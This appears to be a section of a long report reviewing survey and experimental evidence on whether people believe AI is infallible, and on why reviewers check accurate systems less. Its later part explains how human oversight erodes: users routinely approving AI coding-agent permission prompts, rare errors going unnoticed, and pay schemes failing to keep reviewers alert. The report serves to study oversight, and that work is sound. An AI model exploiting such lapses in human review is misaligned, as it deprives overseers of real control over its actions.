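| Human resources | 42 | 19 | 39 |
| Overall | 46 | 19 | 35 |

The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI". That share, 54%, includes the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. More people were willing to trust AI (46%) than unwilling (35%).

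Willingness ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, cautions that the survey was conducted online and that its Nigerian sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The gap between advanced and emerging economies remained after the Melbourne team adjusted for age and education. Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating the lower average in advanced economies as a deficit, because it may reflect reasonable caution.

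In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The researchers suggest that people had learned more about the limits of AI by using it. If so, experience was lowering trust while the systems were improving.

The survey also asked about the negative outcomes of AI, and 54% of people said they had experienced or observed inaccurate results. These people are very unlikely to believe that AI in general never makes mistakes, though some may still believe it of a particular tool. The other 46% may have seen no errors, failed to notice them or hardly used AI, so their share is not an estimate of how many people think AI is infallible.

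Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a US survey conducted with Bentley University. In it, 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and 9% said it does more good than harm. Only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. A person could give the most negative answer to both questions and still think AI's output is always right if, for instance, they fear what employers will do with such a capable machine.

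Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In both surveys, more said worse than better for every task, including driving and giving medical or financial advice. Anyone who thinks AI drives worse than people presumably expects it to make mistakes. Between the two surveys, opinion moved mostly towards the view that AI does about as well as people. The share who thought it worse fell by seven percentage points for driving and five for medical advice, while the share who thought it better hardly changed. For helping students with homework, the share who thought AI better rose from 26% to 29%.

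The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked about government. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey that asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in future and "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes". There were six outcomes:

- services better suited to individual needs (43% confident)
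- lower costs (42%)
- human oversight and final say in critical areas (37%)
- fair and unbiased treatment (35%)
- openness about where agencies use AI (34%)
- protection of personal information (32%)

None of the six outcomes is about accuracy. The OECD describes the 35% of people who were confident in none of them as "very skeptical". This group includes anyone who chose the neutral answer, 5 out of 10, every time, because the OECD counted only ratings of 6 or more as confident. About a quarter of the answers on each outcome were neutral or "do not know". Many people seem to have no settled view of what AI in government would be like, and so probably none about how often it would make mistakes.

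The AI Index also reports a spring 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In it, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Ipsos also asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate, and whether they trust other people not to. Both questions are about fairness, which is different from accuracy, because a system can treat every group equally and still be wrong equally often about each of them.

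The Forecasting Research Institute did ask about accuracy in a survey included in the AI Index. It asked AI experts and members of the public to forecast how well AI would do by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The experts' forecast was 25 points higher than the public's. Across 68 forecasts on various subjects, the experts consistently expected faster progress than the public did. These results suggest that the public is more likely to underestimate AI than to think it perfect, at least on tasks most people have never seen it attempt.

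### Low trust and unchecked output

Other figures from the same Melbourne survey seem to contradict its finding on trust. Among employees, 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Desmarais wrote in the Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* that the vast majority of people use AI every day although they don't trust its output.

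The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and they give the full range of answers for students. Of students who used AI, 76% had done this, but this includes 27% who had done so only "rarely". The 66% figure for employees, which the researchers compare directly with the students' 76%, presumably also includes people who did it rarely. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* repeats the 66% without mentioning frequency, so a reader could easily think that two-thirds of employees never check.

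The trust figures also vary with the setting. Among employees, 52% said they trusted AI at work. If this figure and the 66% describe the same group of people, at least 14% of them relied on unchecked output without being willing to trust AI. The published totals don't show whether the actual share was larger.

Part of the gap may come from what the trust question measures. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* gives relying on AI's output and sharing information with it as examples of trust. Someone who refuses to upload medical records may answer "unwilling" and still accept what a chatbot says about a rash. In all 47 countries, people had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society. People can even have low trust in a system they consider very accurate. Someone who thinks a police face-recognition system never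 misses anyone may want to avoid it for that reason.

Questions about AI in general may also hide what people think of the tools they use. An employee might trust a translation program, distrust chatbots on points of law and answer "neither" when asked about AI. The Melbourne results modestly support this explanation, since willingness differed by only ten points between the most and least trusted uses. But these uses are still broad, since "healthcare AI" covers both a program that reads mammograms and one that books appointments.

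People may leave AI output unchecked for convenience, even if they answer the trust question accurately. An employee who thinks a tool gets one routine email in ten slightly wrong can truthfully call it unreliable, yet may still skip a two-minute check of each email because a mistake takes only five minutes to fix. The survey figures do not separate such cases from unchecked court filings.

Students' answers fit this explanation. Among those who used AI, 81% said they had at some point put less effort into their work because they knew they could rely on it. Pressure may also contribute, since half of employees said they feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. Samantha Gloede, a managing director at KPMG, told Desmarais that people feel they will fall behind their competitors without it.

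The number of reported mistakes is a reason to doubt that most unchecked use comes from a belief that AI is infallible. If the percentages for employees describe the same people, at least 22% had both relied on unchecked output and made a mistake because of AI. These people know that AI can be wrong, but they may have learned it from the mistake, and the survey does not show whether they checked more afterwards.

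According to Melbourne Business School, people with more training and knowledge of AI tended both to trust it more and to engage with it more critically. They may have learned which outputs need attention. This seems to conflict with the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, but the two teams measured knowledge differently. Tully's team mostly used factual tests, while the Melbourne team asked people to rate their own knowledge, which people who like AI may overrate.

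Convenience and the breadth of the trust question seem enough to explain the published figures, even if few people believe that AI is infallible. The surveys can't rule out that a minority believes it. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people how often they think one tool errs on one task, whether they checked its last answer, and why or why not.

### Why surveys mostly measure trust

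These surveys mostly measure trust, along with hopes and worries about AI's effects. None uses a validated scale of belief in AI's infallibility, meaning a set of questions that researchers have tested to make sure they measure that belief consistently. The questionnaires on the perfect automation schema and the machine heuristic come closer to measuring it, but a person can score high on either and still expect some errors.

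Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, developed a Cybernetics Attitude Scale because he thought that most writing on attitudes to computers was polemical and included no measurements. Canadian researchers had earlier studied these attitudes using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to go together. One of the seven groups they found reflected a view of the computer as a "supermachine". It accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in people's answers, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain which kinds of people held this view.

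A good question would be how many of a specific tool's next 1,000 answers on a specific task people expect to be wrong. Ahl's statement about 10% is the only item in these surveys that gives an error rate for the machines people were already using, and it is far too coarse to separate a person who expects one error in 20 from a person who expects none. A second question would be needed to find out whether people think the answers need checking.

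Pollsters would need to word their questions carefully. If they had asked Skitka's students only whether their aid was 100% reliable, they would have counted three of them as believing it infallible, even though those three also gave it a failure rate above zero.

Careless answers can also distort estimates of a rare belief. Suppose that 2% of the public think a certain chatbot never errs, and that 3% of everyone else tick that answer by mistake. The poll result would be about 5%, and roughly 60% of the people counted as believers would not hold the belief. If the pollster asked twice, in different words, and counted only people who gave that answer both times, the share counted by mistake would fall to about 4%, as long as mistakes on the two questions were unrelated.

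## How the belief differs between groups

An average for the whole public can hide a group in which many people believe AI is infallible. Researchers have studied patients, clinicians, lawyers, officials, AI developers and people who applied for a job or a loan through an AI system, mostly with interviews or small surveys. Few researchers asked how often participants thought a system made mistakes. More often they asked how many mistakes participants would accept, or whether they trusted the system. The results therefore show more about the demand that AI make no mistakes than about the belief that it makes none.

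### Patients

The Swedish women who expected technology to make no mistakes had volunteered for an interview at a screening clinic. Viberg Johansson and colleagues invited 63 women and interviewed the 16 who agreed, for 15 to 36 minutes each. Eleven had a university education, and most had high trust in healthcare. The interviewer asked whether an AI missing signs of cancer would be different from a doctor missing them. That question invites a comparison, so some of the women may not have held machines to a stricter standard until the interviewer asked.

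One woman said of hospitals and AI that "if they have chosen it, it is because it's very effective and accurate". A patient who trusts her hospital in this way, and who also thinks hospitals should use only error-free machines, might conclude that its machines are error-free. But all 16 women preferred humans to AI and wanted at least one radiologist to stay involved, so they don't seem to have drawn that conclusion.

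In spring 2025, a larger Swedish study sent a survey to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. The survey asked how often an AI system could acceptably miss or misjudge a case in several healthcare scenarios, compared with healthcare's current accuracy. Many members of the public wanted no missed cases, while physicians accepted a small margin of error. Trust in the technology was only moderate, which suggests that many people who demanded near-perfect AI did not believe it already existed.

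About 155 members of the public (31%) and about 225 physicians (45%) replied. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but this is still better evidence than most because the people invited were chosen at random. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) points out that earlier studies often recruited from online panels whose members had already signed up to answer surveys.

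A demand for no missed cases is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose that 1,000 people report chest pain and 50 of them are having a heart attack. A system that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses no heart attacks, so its sensitivity, the share of ill people it catches, is 100%. But it also sends the other 950 people unnecessarily, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition it clears, is zero. Someone who wants no missed cases may be willing to accept those unnecessary trips without believing that the system is infallible.

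*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with this disease, which damages central vision, cared little about whether a human or AI decided if they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and a second check of the result, and they valued the check almost equally from a human or an AI. The study used conjoint analysis, in which people rank imaginary services that differ in several features and researchers work out how much each feature mattered.

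This seems to contradict the Swedish interviews, in which most women forgave a radiologist more readily than a machine. The difference may arise because the women talked about how a mistake would feel, while the patients with macular disease chose between services with stated error rates. Even so, several of those patients commented that nobody should use AI for this. Their rankings can't show whether any of them thought AI was infallible, because the researchers had already told them that each service made errors.

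Other patients hoped AI would make fewer mistakes but also feared its errors. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* describes focus groups in which one participant said that AI never gets tired and makes fewer mistakes, "depending on how it is trained". Many worried about misdiagnosis, above all because of poor or biased training data. Radiology Business' *Most women view mammography AI positively but still want human readers involved* reports similarly mixed views among 8,355 women in Norway's breast screening programme. Most would take part in a study of AI that supported radiologists' decisions (64%) or sorted the images first (55%), but they still wanted human readers. Researchers had written to more than 84,000 women, and fewer than one in ten replied.

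### Clinicians

Hospital staff also accept fewer errors from AI than from people, though the evidence from Copenhagen is not as firm as the averages make it seem. Lenskjold and colleagues polled staff at a morning meeting on the error rates they would accept from each, and 45 answered both questions. The average was 4.5 percentage points lower for AI, but this excludes one outlier who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including this person would shrink the gap to about 3.3 points. The radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators answered anonymously and the team did not record their jobs, so it is unknown whether radiologists were stricter than secretaries.

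On average, these staff accepted some errors from AI rather than demanding none. So did the medical specialists in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology. About 630 people answered the questions on performance. For disease screening, 64.1% thought AI would have to do better than the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for supporting a specialist's diagnosis. That standard still allows errors, since a tool that missed nine cases in 100 would meet it if the average specialist missed ten.

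These clinicians set a higher standard when a specialist would be there to catch mistakes, perhaps because they saw little use in advice that was no better than an average specialist's. But a tool can help a specialist without being more accurate. If the tool and the specialist each miss ten cancers in 100, and never the same ones, together they could find all 100, provided the specialist recognises when the tool is right.

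Specialties also differed in how many people wanted AI to beat even the best specialist. For screening, 21.7% of radiologists and radiation oncologists, 20.6% of dermatologists and 10.5% of ophthalmologists wanted this. For decision support, the figures were 30.9%, 23.9% and 19.0%. All three groups are experts in reading images, so that expertise doesn't determine how high a standard a person sets for AI.

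Clinicians' trust in AI also depends on how sick the patient is. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, including 39 from intensive care and 13 from emergency departments. Forty-three (75%) would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, 27 (47%) for patients whose condition was getting worse, and 25 (44%) for critically ill patients. The share who strongly distrusted the recommendations rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill.

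At least 18 of the 43 clinicians who would trust AI for stable patients would not trust it for critically ill ones. Someone who thought AI infallible would expect no harm from trusting it, however ill the patient, so these clinicians presumably expected it to make mistakes in critical cases. This is evidence that the belief in AI's infallibility is not widespread. However, the 18 could still have thought AI infallible in simple cases, and the survey doesn't show how many errors the other 25 expected.

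Two other answers also suggest that respondents did not see AI as infallible. Forty-five of the 57 respondents (79%) said that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, and only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts. Seven preferred recommendations with links to the evidence, which someone who thought the system infallible would hardly need. However, each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so the links may not explain the preference.

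The clinicians were volunteers, and the researchers couldn't calculate a response rate because they had also recruited through flyers and word of mouth. Most of the 57 clinicians had never used AI in clinical practice. Of the 22 who had, 17 were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations and two were not confident at all. The confident users may have had a sensible estimate of the error rate, but a few of them could have stopped expecting errors.

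Experts on medical AI worry that other people trust it blindly. *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, 2025) reports 15 interviews held in 2023 with 17 experts in Germany. Some described users who prefer a system's suggestion and ignore correct information that contradicts it, especially under time pressure. Some also said that people expect too much of AI and are little aware of its limits. A consultant on medical products explained that because AI works by statistics, "there will always be things where you can be wrong".

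These experts were describing other people's beliefs, and the interviewers had asked them about problems. Excessive expectations could include a belief that AI is infallible, but a nurse who accepts a recommendation because the ward is short-staffed may not think the AI is infallible. In a second paper on the same interviews, *Improving AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems and Their Integration Into Care* (2025), Giebel reports a proposal to plant wrong recommendations to check whether users are alert. This would detect people who don't check recommendations, whatever their reason. The 17 experts included one representative of patients, one of physicians and two developers, far too few to compare those groups.

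### Lawyers, officials and journalists

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Some were practitioners, and others were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Worry about invented output was widespread across the group. One of the legal interviewees said it was now "a little shameful to even just use ChatGPT for legal work". Two legal interviewees are too few to show that lawyers are more cautious than people in medicine, though one might expect that after cases like *Mata*.

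Yu and colleagues interviewed people who had thought about AI more than most of their peers, some of whom they found through articles the interviewees had published about AI in their field. Several described other people's mistaken beliefs. A legal interviewee said that people give AI "an unnecessary and undeserved veneer of neutrality and objectivity", which resembles the machine heuristic more than a belief in infallibility. A medical interviewee said that some clinicians know too little about modern machine learning to judge which models are good. The researchers concluded that such people may choose tools because they are overconfident in what AI can do.

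Interviewees were more comfortable with tools whose errors were easy to see. One public-sector interviewee used AI to write spreadsheet formulas and noticed mistakes at once, because a wrong formula didn't work. Since checking took seconds, this person could rely on the tool every day without expecting it to be right every time. Errors in a risk assessment in a criminal case are much harder to notice.

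Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The legal interviewee who had talked about neutrality explained that defence lawyers could once question the probation officer or other expert who made such a prediction. Now the lawyer may get only a number and has nobody to cross-examine. When nobody can question the score, the court comes close to presuming it correct, even if neither the judge nor the lawyer thinks the system is infallible. The same interviewee said that judges may hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election. This is one lawyer's account, and judges might describe their reasons differently.

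*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) reports that interviewees described enthusiasm about AI among Indian officials and high trust in automation. They said people saw public-sector AI projects as a way to modernise inefficient services. AI gained authority because people thought it was neutral and free of human involvement. Researchers and civil society groups found it very hard to assess high-stakes systems because they often couldn't get the data or documentation.

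These conditions could help a belief in infallibility survive. If nobody outside an agency can test its system, people may take the lack of reported errors as a sign that the system makes none. But the interviewees were describing a general attitude, and the study predates today's chatbots. Its findings are consistent with the Melbourne survey, which found that people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI. They don't show how many Indian officials think a particular system never errs.

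Managers who choose AI systems may have more reason to worry about them than to idealise them. *Always Trust the Advice of AI in Difficulties?* describes a survey of 558 people who owned or used AI systems for making decisions. They were mostly anxious about the risks and had mixed views on how useful and fair the results were. Their attitudes depended mainly on personal traits and on how involved and accountable they were in their field. However, people who worry about a system's risks may still believe it is accurate, since an owner might fear a data leak or a lawsuit even if the system were always right.

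### Developers and the people AI judges

People who build AI systems see them fail during testing, so they should be among the least likely to think them infallible. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners, including company heads and researchers, and seven decision subjects (five who had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services). One practitioner said that all AI is biased because of the quality and quantity of its data, and wanted users to understand what AI can and cannot do.

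Practitioners can misjudge how well a system works for its users. One said that if people use a system and don't complain much, its makers can assume that trust is intact. Continued use with few complaints may indicate trust, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom learns what the system got wrong, and so is unlikely to complain about it.

The decision subjects wanted a way to challenge the result. One wanted to negotiate with the system and point out what it had overlooked, so this person didn't think it infallible. Another wanted it to be more tolerant of people's mistakes. However, one decision subject preferred decisions made by a machine alone to decisions made by a machine and a human together, because "then you know what to expect". This person wanted predictability, and a system that always makes the same mistake is also predictable.

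The practitioners and decision subjects agreed that a system's performance and errors affect trust, so Vereschak and colleagues concentrated on their disagreements about transparency, AI literacy and interaction. The groups were too small for a numerical comparison. Even if five of the seven people in one group and one of the seven in the other had thought AI infallible, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The decision subjects were also unusual, since four of the seven had a background in computing or engineering. The paper cites research by Ramesh and colleagues in which decision subjects overtrusted AI because they saw it as a higher authority on financial decisions. People with less technical knowledge, or more need of a loan, may therefore think differently from the decision subjects in this study.

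*How IT Professionals Perceive Artificial Intelligence Myths* (López-Baldominos, Pospelova and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, in which 153 IT professionals in 19 European countries rated nine statements about AI. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that "AI will solve everything". That statement is about what AI can achieve, and none of the nine was about how often it makes mistakes. A person could disagree that AI will solve everything and still think that a particular program reads X-rays perfectly.

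López-Baldominos and colleagues gave each person a score out of 45 for "correct" answers. People who rated their own AI knowledge as none or basic averaged 32.2, compared with 32.3 for intermediate and 32.9 for advanced or expert. The correlation between self-rated knowledge and score was 0.13, so differences in self-rated knowledge accounted for under 2% of the variation in scores. With 153 people, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

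The researchers suggest that general training in computing protects people from myths about AI, whether or not they specialise in AI. The survey can't confirm this because it included nobody from outside IT. The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. On two of the nine statements, including "General super intelligent AI is just years away", people scored highest by neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The total score therefore partly measures caution about forecasts, which has little to do with error rates.

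### AI knowledge and reliance in a security task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects behaviour. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

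This curve may help explain why other studies disagree about how reliance varies with AI knowledge. A study of mostly beginners and people with a little knowledge could find that reliance rises with knowledge, while one comparing people with a little knowledge to specialists could find that it falls. A single correlation can also miss a rise followed by a fall, although the three averages for IT professionals don't suggest that pattern.

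The participants came from the general population, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of knowing about AI than about how soldiers behave. An officer who has trained with a system for months knows more about its errors than a survey participant does, and also answers to a chain of command. The experiment can't show how many participants thought the AI was infallible, because it measured reliance, which also depended on the difficulty of the task.

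### Expertise, experience of errors and the cost of a mistake

The table sets out which meaning of "infallible" each group's evidence bears on.

| Group | Evidence | Meaning it bears on | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | Viberg Johansson and colleagues; University of Gothenburg | Error-free demand | Moderate: 16 interviews, plus a random sample with a 31% response rate |
| Clinicians' standards | Lenskjold and colleagues; *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* | A milder form of the error-free demand | Moderate: about 630 specialists and one informal poll |
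| Clinicians' trust | Darla and colleagues | Indirect evidence against the belief that AI never errs | Weak: 57 volunteers and hypothetical cases |
| Medical AI experts | Giebel | Errors too rare to check, as a belief about other people | Weak: 17 people, second-hand |
| Lawyers, officials and journalists | Yu and colleagues; *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* | Presumption of correctness | Weak: few interviews, partly second-hand |
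| Owners and users of decision systems | *Always Trust the Advice of AI in Difficulties?* | None directly | Weak: 558 people, but about risk and fairness |
| AI practitioners and decision subjects | Vereschak and colleagues | None directly | Very weak: seven people in each group |
| IT professionals | López-Baldominos and colleagues | None directly | Very weak: no question about error |
| Adults in a security task | Horowitz and Kahn | None directly, since it measured reliance | Strong for reliance, weak for belief |

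Expertise explains at most some of these differences. The Swedish physicians accepted a small margin of error while many members of the public accepted none, perhaps because doctors know how often their colleagues are wrong. However, the Copenhagen staff knew AI well but still set a stricter limit for the algorithm than for people. Radiologists were stricter than ophthalmologists. In the aircraft task, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew almost nothing.

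Experience of errors could matter more than general knowledge. The Copenhagen team became sceptical after the AI misread a single knee, but nobody had surveyed the staff beforehand, so it is unclear whether their standards changed. By contrast, the professionals whom Yu and colleagues interviewed said that views of AI in all four fields became more positive as people used it more. One had asked a chatbot for a vaccine analogy suited to Black and African American communities and received one about bulletproof vests, but the model no longer did this when they tried again later. Using a tool can therefore raise or lower trust, depending partly on whether the tool improves. A study would have to record the errors each person had seen to separate these effects.

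The harm a mistake would cause fits more of the evidence, at least for the number of errors people accept. A patient whose cancer is missed may die of it, while a false alarm means an anxious wait and another appointment. Physicians see both the missed cases and the queue of healthy people waiting for tests. The University of Gothenburg similarly attributes the gap between the Swedish public and physicians to different ways of weighing missed cases against unnecessary follow-up. The Atlanta clinicians trusted AI less when patients were sicker, and the American professionals accepted it more readily for routine administration than for decisions about patients.

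The Swedish women saw mistakes as human and forgave radiologists more readily than AI, although a missed cancer does the same harm whoever misses it. Their stricter standard for AI therefore seems to depend partly on their idea of what machines are like. The patients with macular disease saw the error rates and hardly distinguished between humans and AI, which suggests that such ideas matter less when people have figures to compare.

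None of this shows that one group is more likely than another to believe that a system never errs. If researchers asked 16 randomly chosen patients and none held the belief, up to 17% of all such patients could still hold it, at 95% confidence. For a group of seven, the limit is 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a profession in which 2% hold the belief and one in which 6% do, a survey would need about 370 people from each. The Norwegian survey and the survey of specialists were large enough overall, but they covered attitudes to AI and acceptable performance, and neither compared the error rates that different professions expected.

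## Why more accurate systems are checked less

Making a system more accurate gives people less reason to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among operators of automated industrial processes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, mostly watching the machine and stepping in when it failed. Watching was exhausting, and operators who no longer ran the process by hand lost the skills they would need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that automation could increase the need for training, because the operator's few remaining interventions were crucial.

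Researchers call it complacency when a person monitors a system less closely than they should and so misses its failures. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. An operator with three alarms to answer, for example, may ignore the most reliable controller because it is the least likely to need help. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

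### Errors too rare to notice

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer finds an error about once in 20 checks. At 99% accuracy this falls to once in 200, and at 99.9% to once in 2,000. At five minutes per check, finding one error in the 99% accurate system takes almost 17 hours.

Reviewers who check an accurate system less will see even fewer of its errors. Suppose a clerk receives 50 outputs a day from a system that is 99% accurate and checks one in ten. The system makes an error about every two days, but the clerk will find one only about every 20 working days. If the clerk counts unchecked outputs as successes, errors will seem almost nonexistent. High accuracy can therefore lead even someone who started with a sensible estimate to believe the system is infallible.

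People also miss a larger share of their targets when those targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this effect in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, and reported it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Of the images to be labelled, 20% showed blasts, immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. They varied how often blasts appeared among the images that came with feedback. Participants missed fewer blasts when the feedback images were a balanced mix of blasts and other cells, so their vigilance seems to have depended partly on how often they had recently seen a blast.

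These participants were not reviewing AI output, and one image in five is not very rare. A reviewer of a 99% accurate system would see errors 20 times less often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, uses the same effect to argue that output can take more effort to verify as it becomes more accurate.

People react strongly to failures they notice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people took a picture-memory test with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. A failure by the aid changed their trust more than a success did, and lowered it further when their final answer was also wrong. But participants learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. A clerk who approves a wrong benefit payment on a system's advice may never find out, in which case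 the error won't lower the clerk's trust.

Software developers now face this problem daily. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and suggests that many users do so without reviewing the command. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the tool run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom.

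The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. The approval rate for harmful commands would be more informative. Anthropic also published the figure while arguing for fewer prompts. Experienced users may have become complacent, but The Decoder notes that the product was also improving, so some of their extra trust may have been justified.

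### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

An employer can pay reviewers to stay alert, but this becomes more expensive as the system improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right, so a bonus for being right gives little reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this rising cost the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarizes their research.

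Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if a reviewer's pay depends only on accuracy, even under an elaborate pay scheme, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the system's errors become rarer. In a simple case of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1, which catches a share *x* of the errors and costs the reviewer *x*²/2. The employer pays *R* for each correct result. If the system's error rate is *e*, the expected pay is *R*(1 − *e* + *ex*), and the reviewer does best by choosing *x* = *Re*. To get the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay 0.5/*e* per correct result, which is 5 units when the system errs in 10% of cases, 50 when it errs in 1% and 500 when it errs in 0.1%.

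The employer can avoid this by planting errors and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If one output in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is 10 units, the same reviewer chooses an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the system is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

The reviewer in this model knows the system's exact error rate and stops checking anyway. The model leaves out professional pride and fear of harming someone, which may keep a surgeon alert even without a bonus. But these motives also matter less often when the system is nearly always right.

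### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people take less care with a better system. He hired 181 professional recruiters, and each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, a "perfect" one that reported the true answer, or no AI.

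Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments. They judged four applicants without the AI, then eight with it, and received feedback on all 12. The results come from the remaining 32 applicants, whom they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the score from 1 to 10 combines whether a decision was right with the recruiter's confidence. The results with AI are the averages for recruiters without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

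| AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI did slightly worse than those with the 75% accurate one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time in the share of correct decisions, but only about one time in 20 in scores. The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each applicant. Those with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the experiment is stronger evidence that recruiters worked harder when they knew their AI was weaker than that they "fell asleep" with a good one.

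Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have affected how hard they worked.

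Dell'Acqua told the recruiters who used the perfect AI that its recommendations had been right in more than 99% of cases. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake because the AI was always right on this task. Most of them evidently did not treat it as infallible. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained less from it than the others (10.9 percentage points against 16.8), although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

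Dell'Acqua also built a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and can either accept it or put in the effort to learn the right answer for certain. Suppose half of the applicants are suitable and the effort of a full check is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter then checks only when the AI's signal leaves at least a 10% chance of error. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, his formulas imply that the recruiter checks 80% of applicants and misjudges 1.0% of all applicants. With one that is right 87.5% of the time, the recruiter checks only 41% and misjudges 1.6%. The recruiter is still better off, because the time saved is worth more than the extra mistakes, but applicants who are wrongly rejected probably are not.

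In this model a check always gives the right answer, so checking can never make a decision worse. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so when they overruled the AI, they could replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

### When human review helps

Human review removes some errors and adds others. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects an error, and *f* the chance that the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The reviewer corrects a share (1 − *a*)*d* of all outputs and introduces errors into a share *af*. If the added errors are as harmful as the corrected ones, review helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

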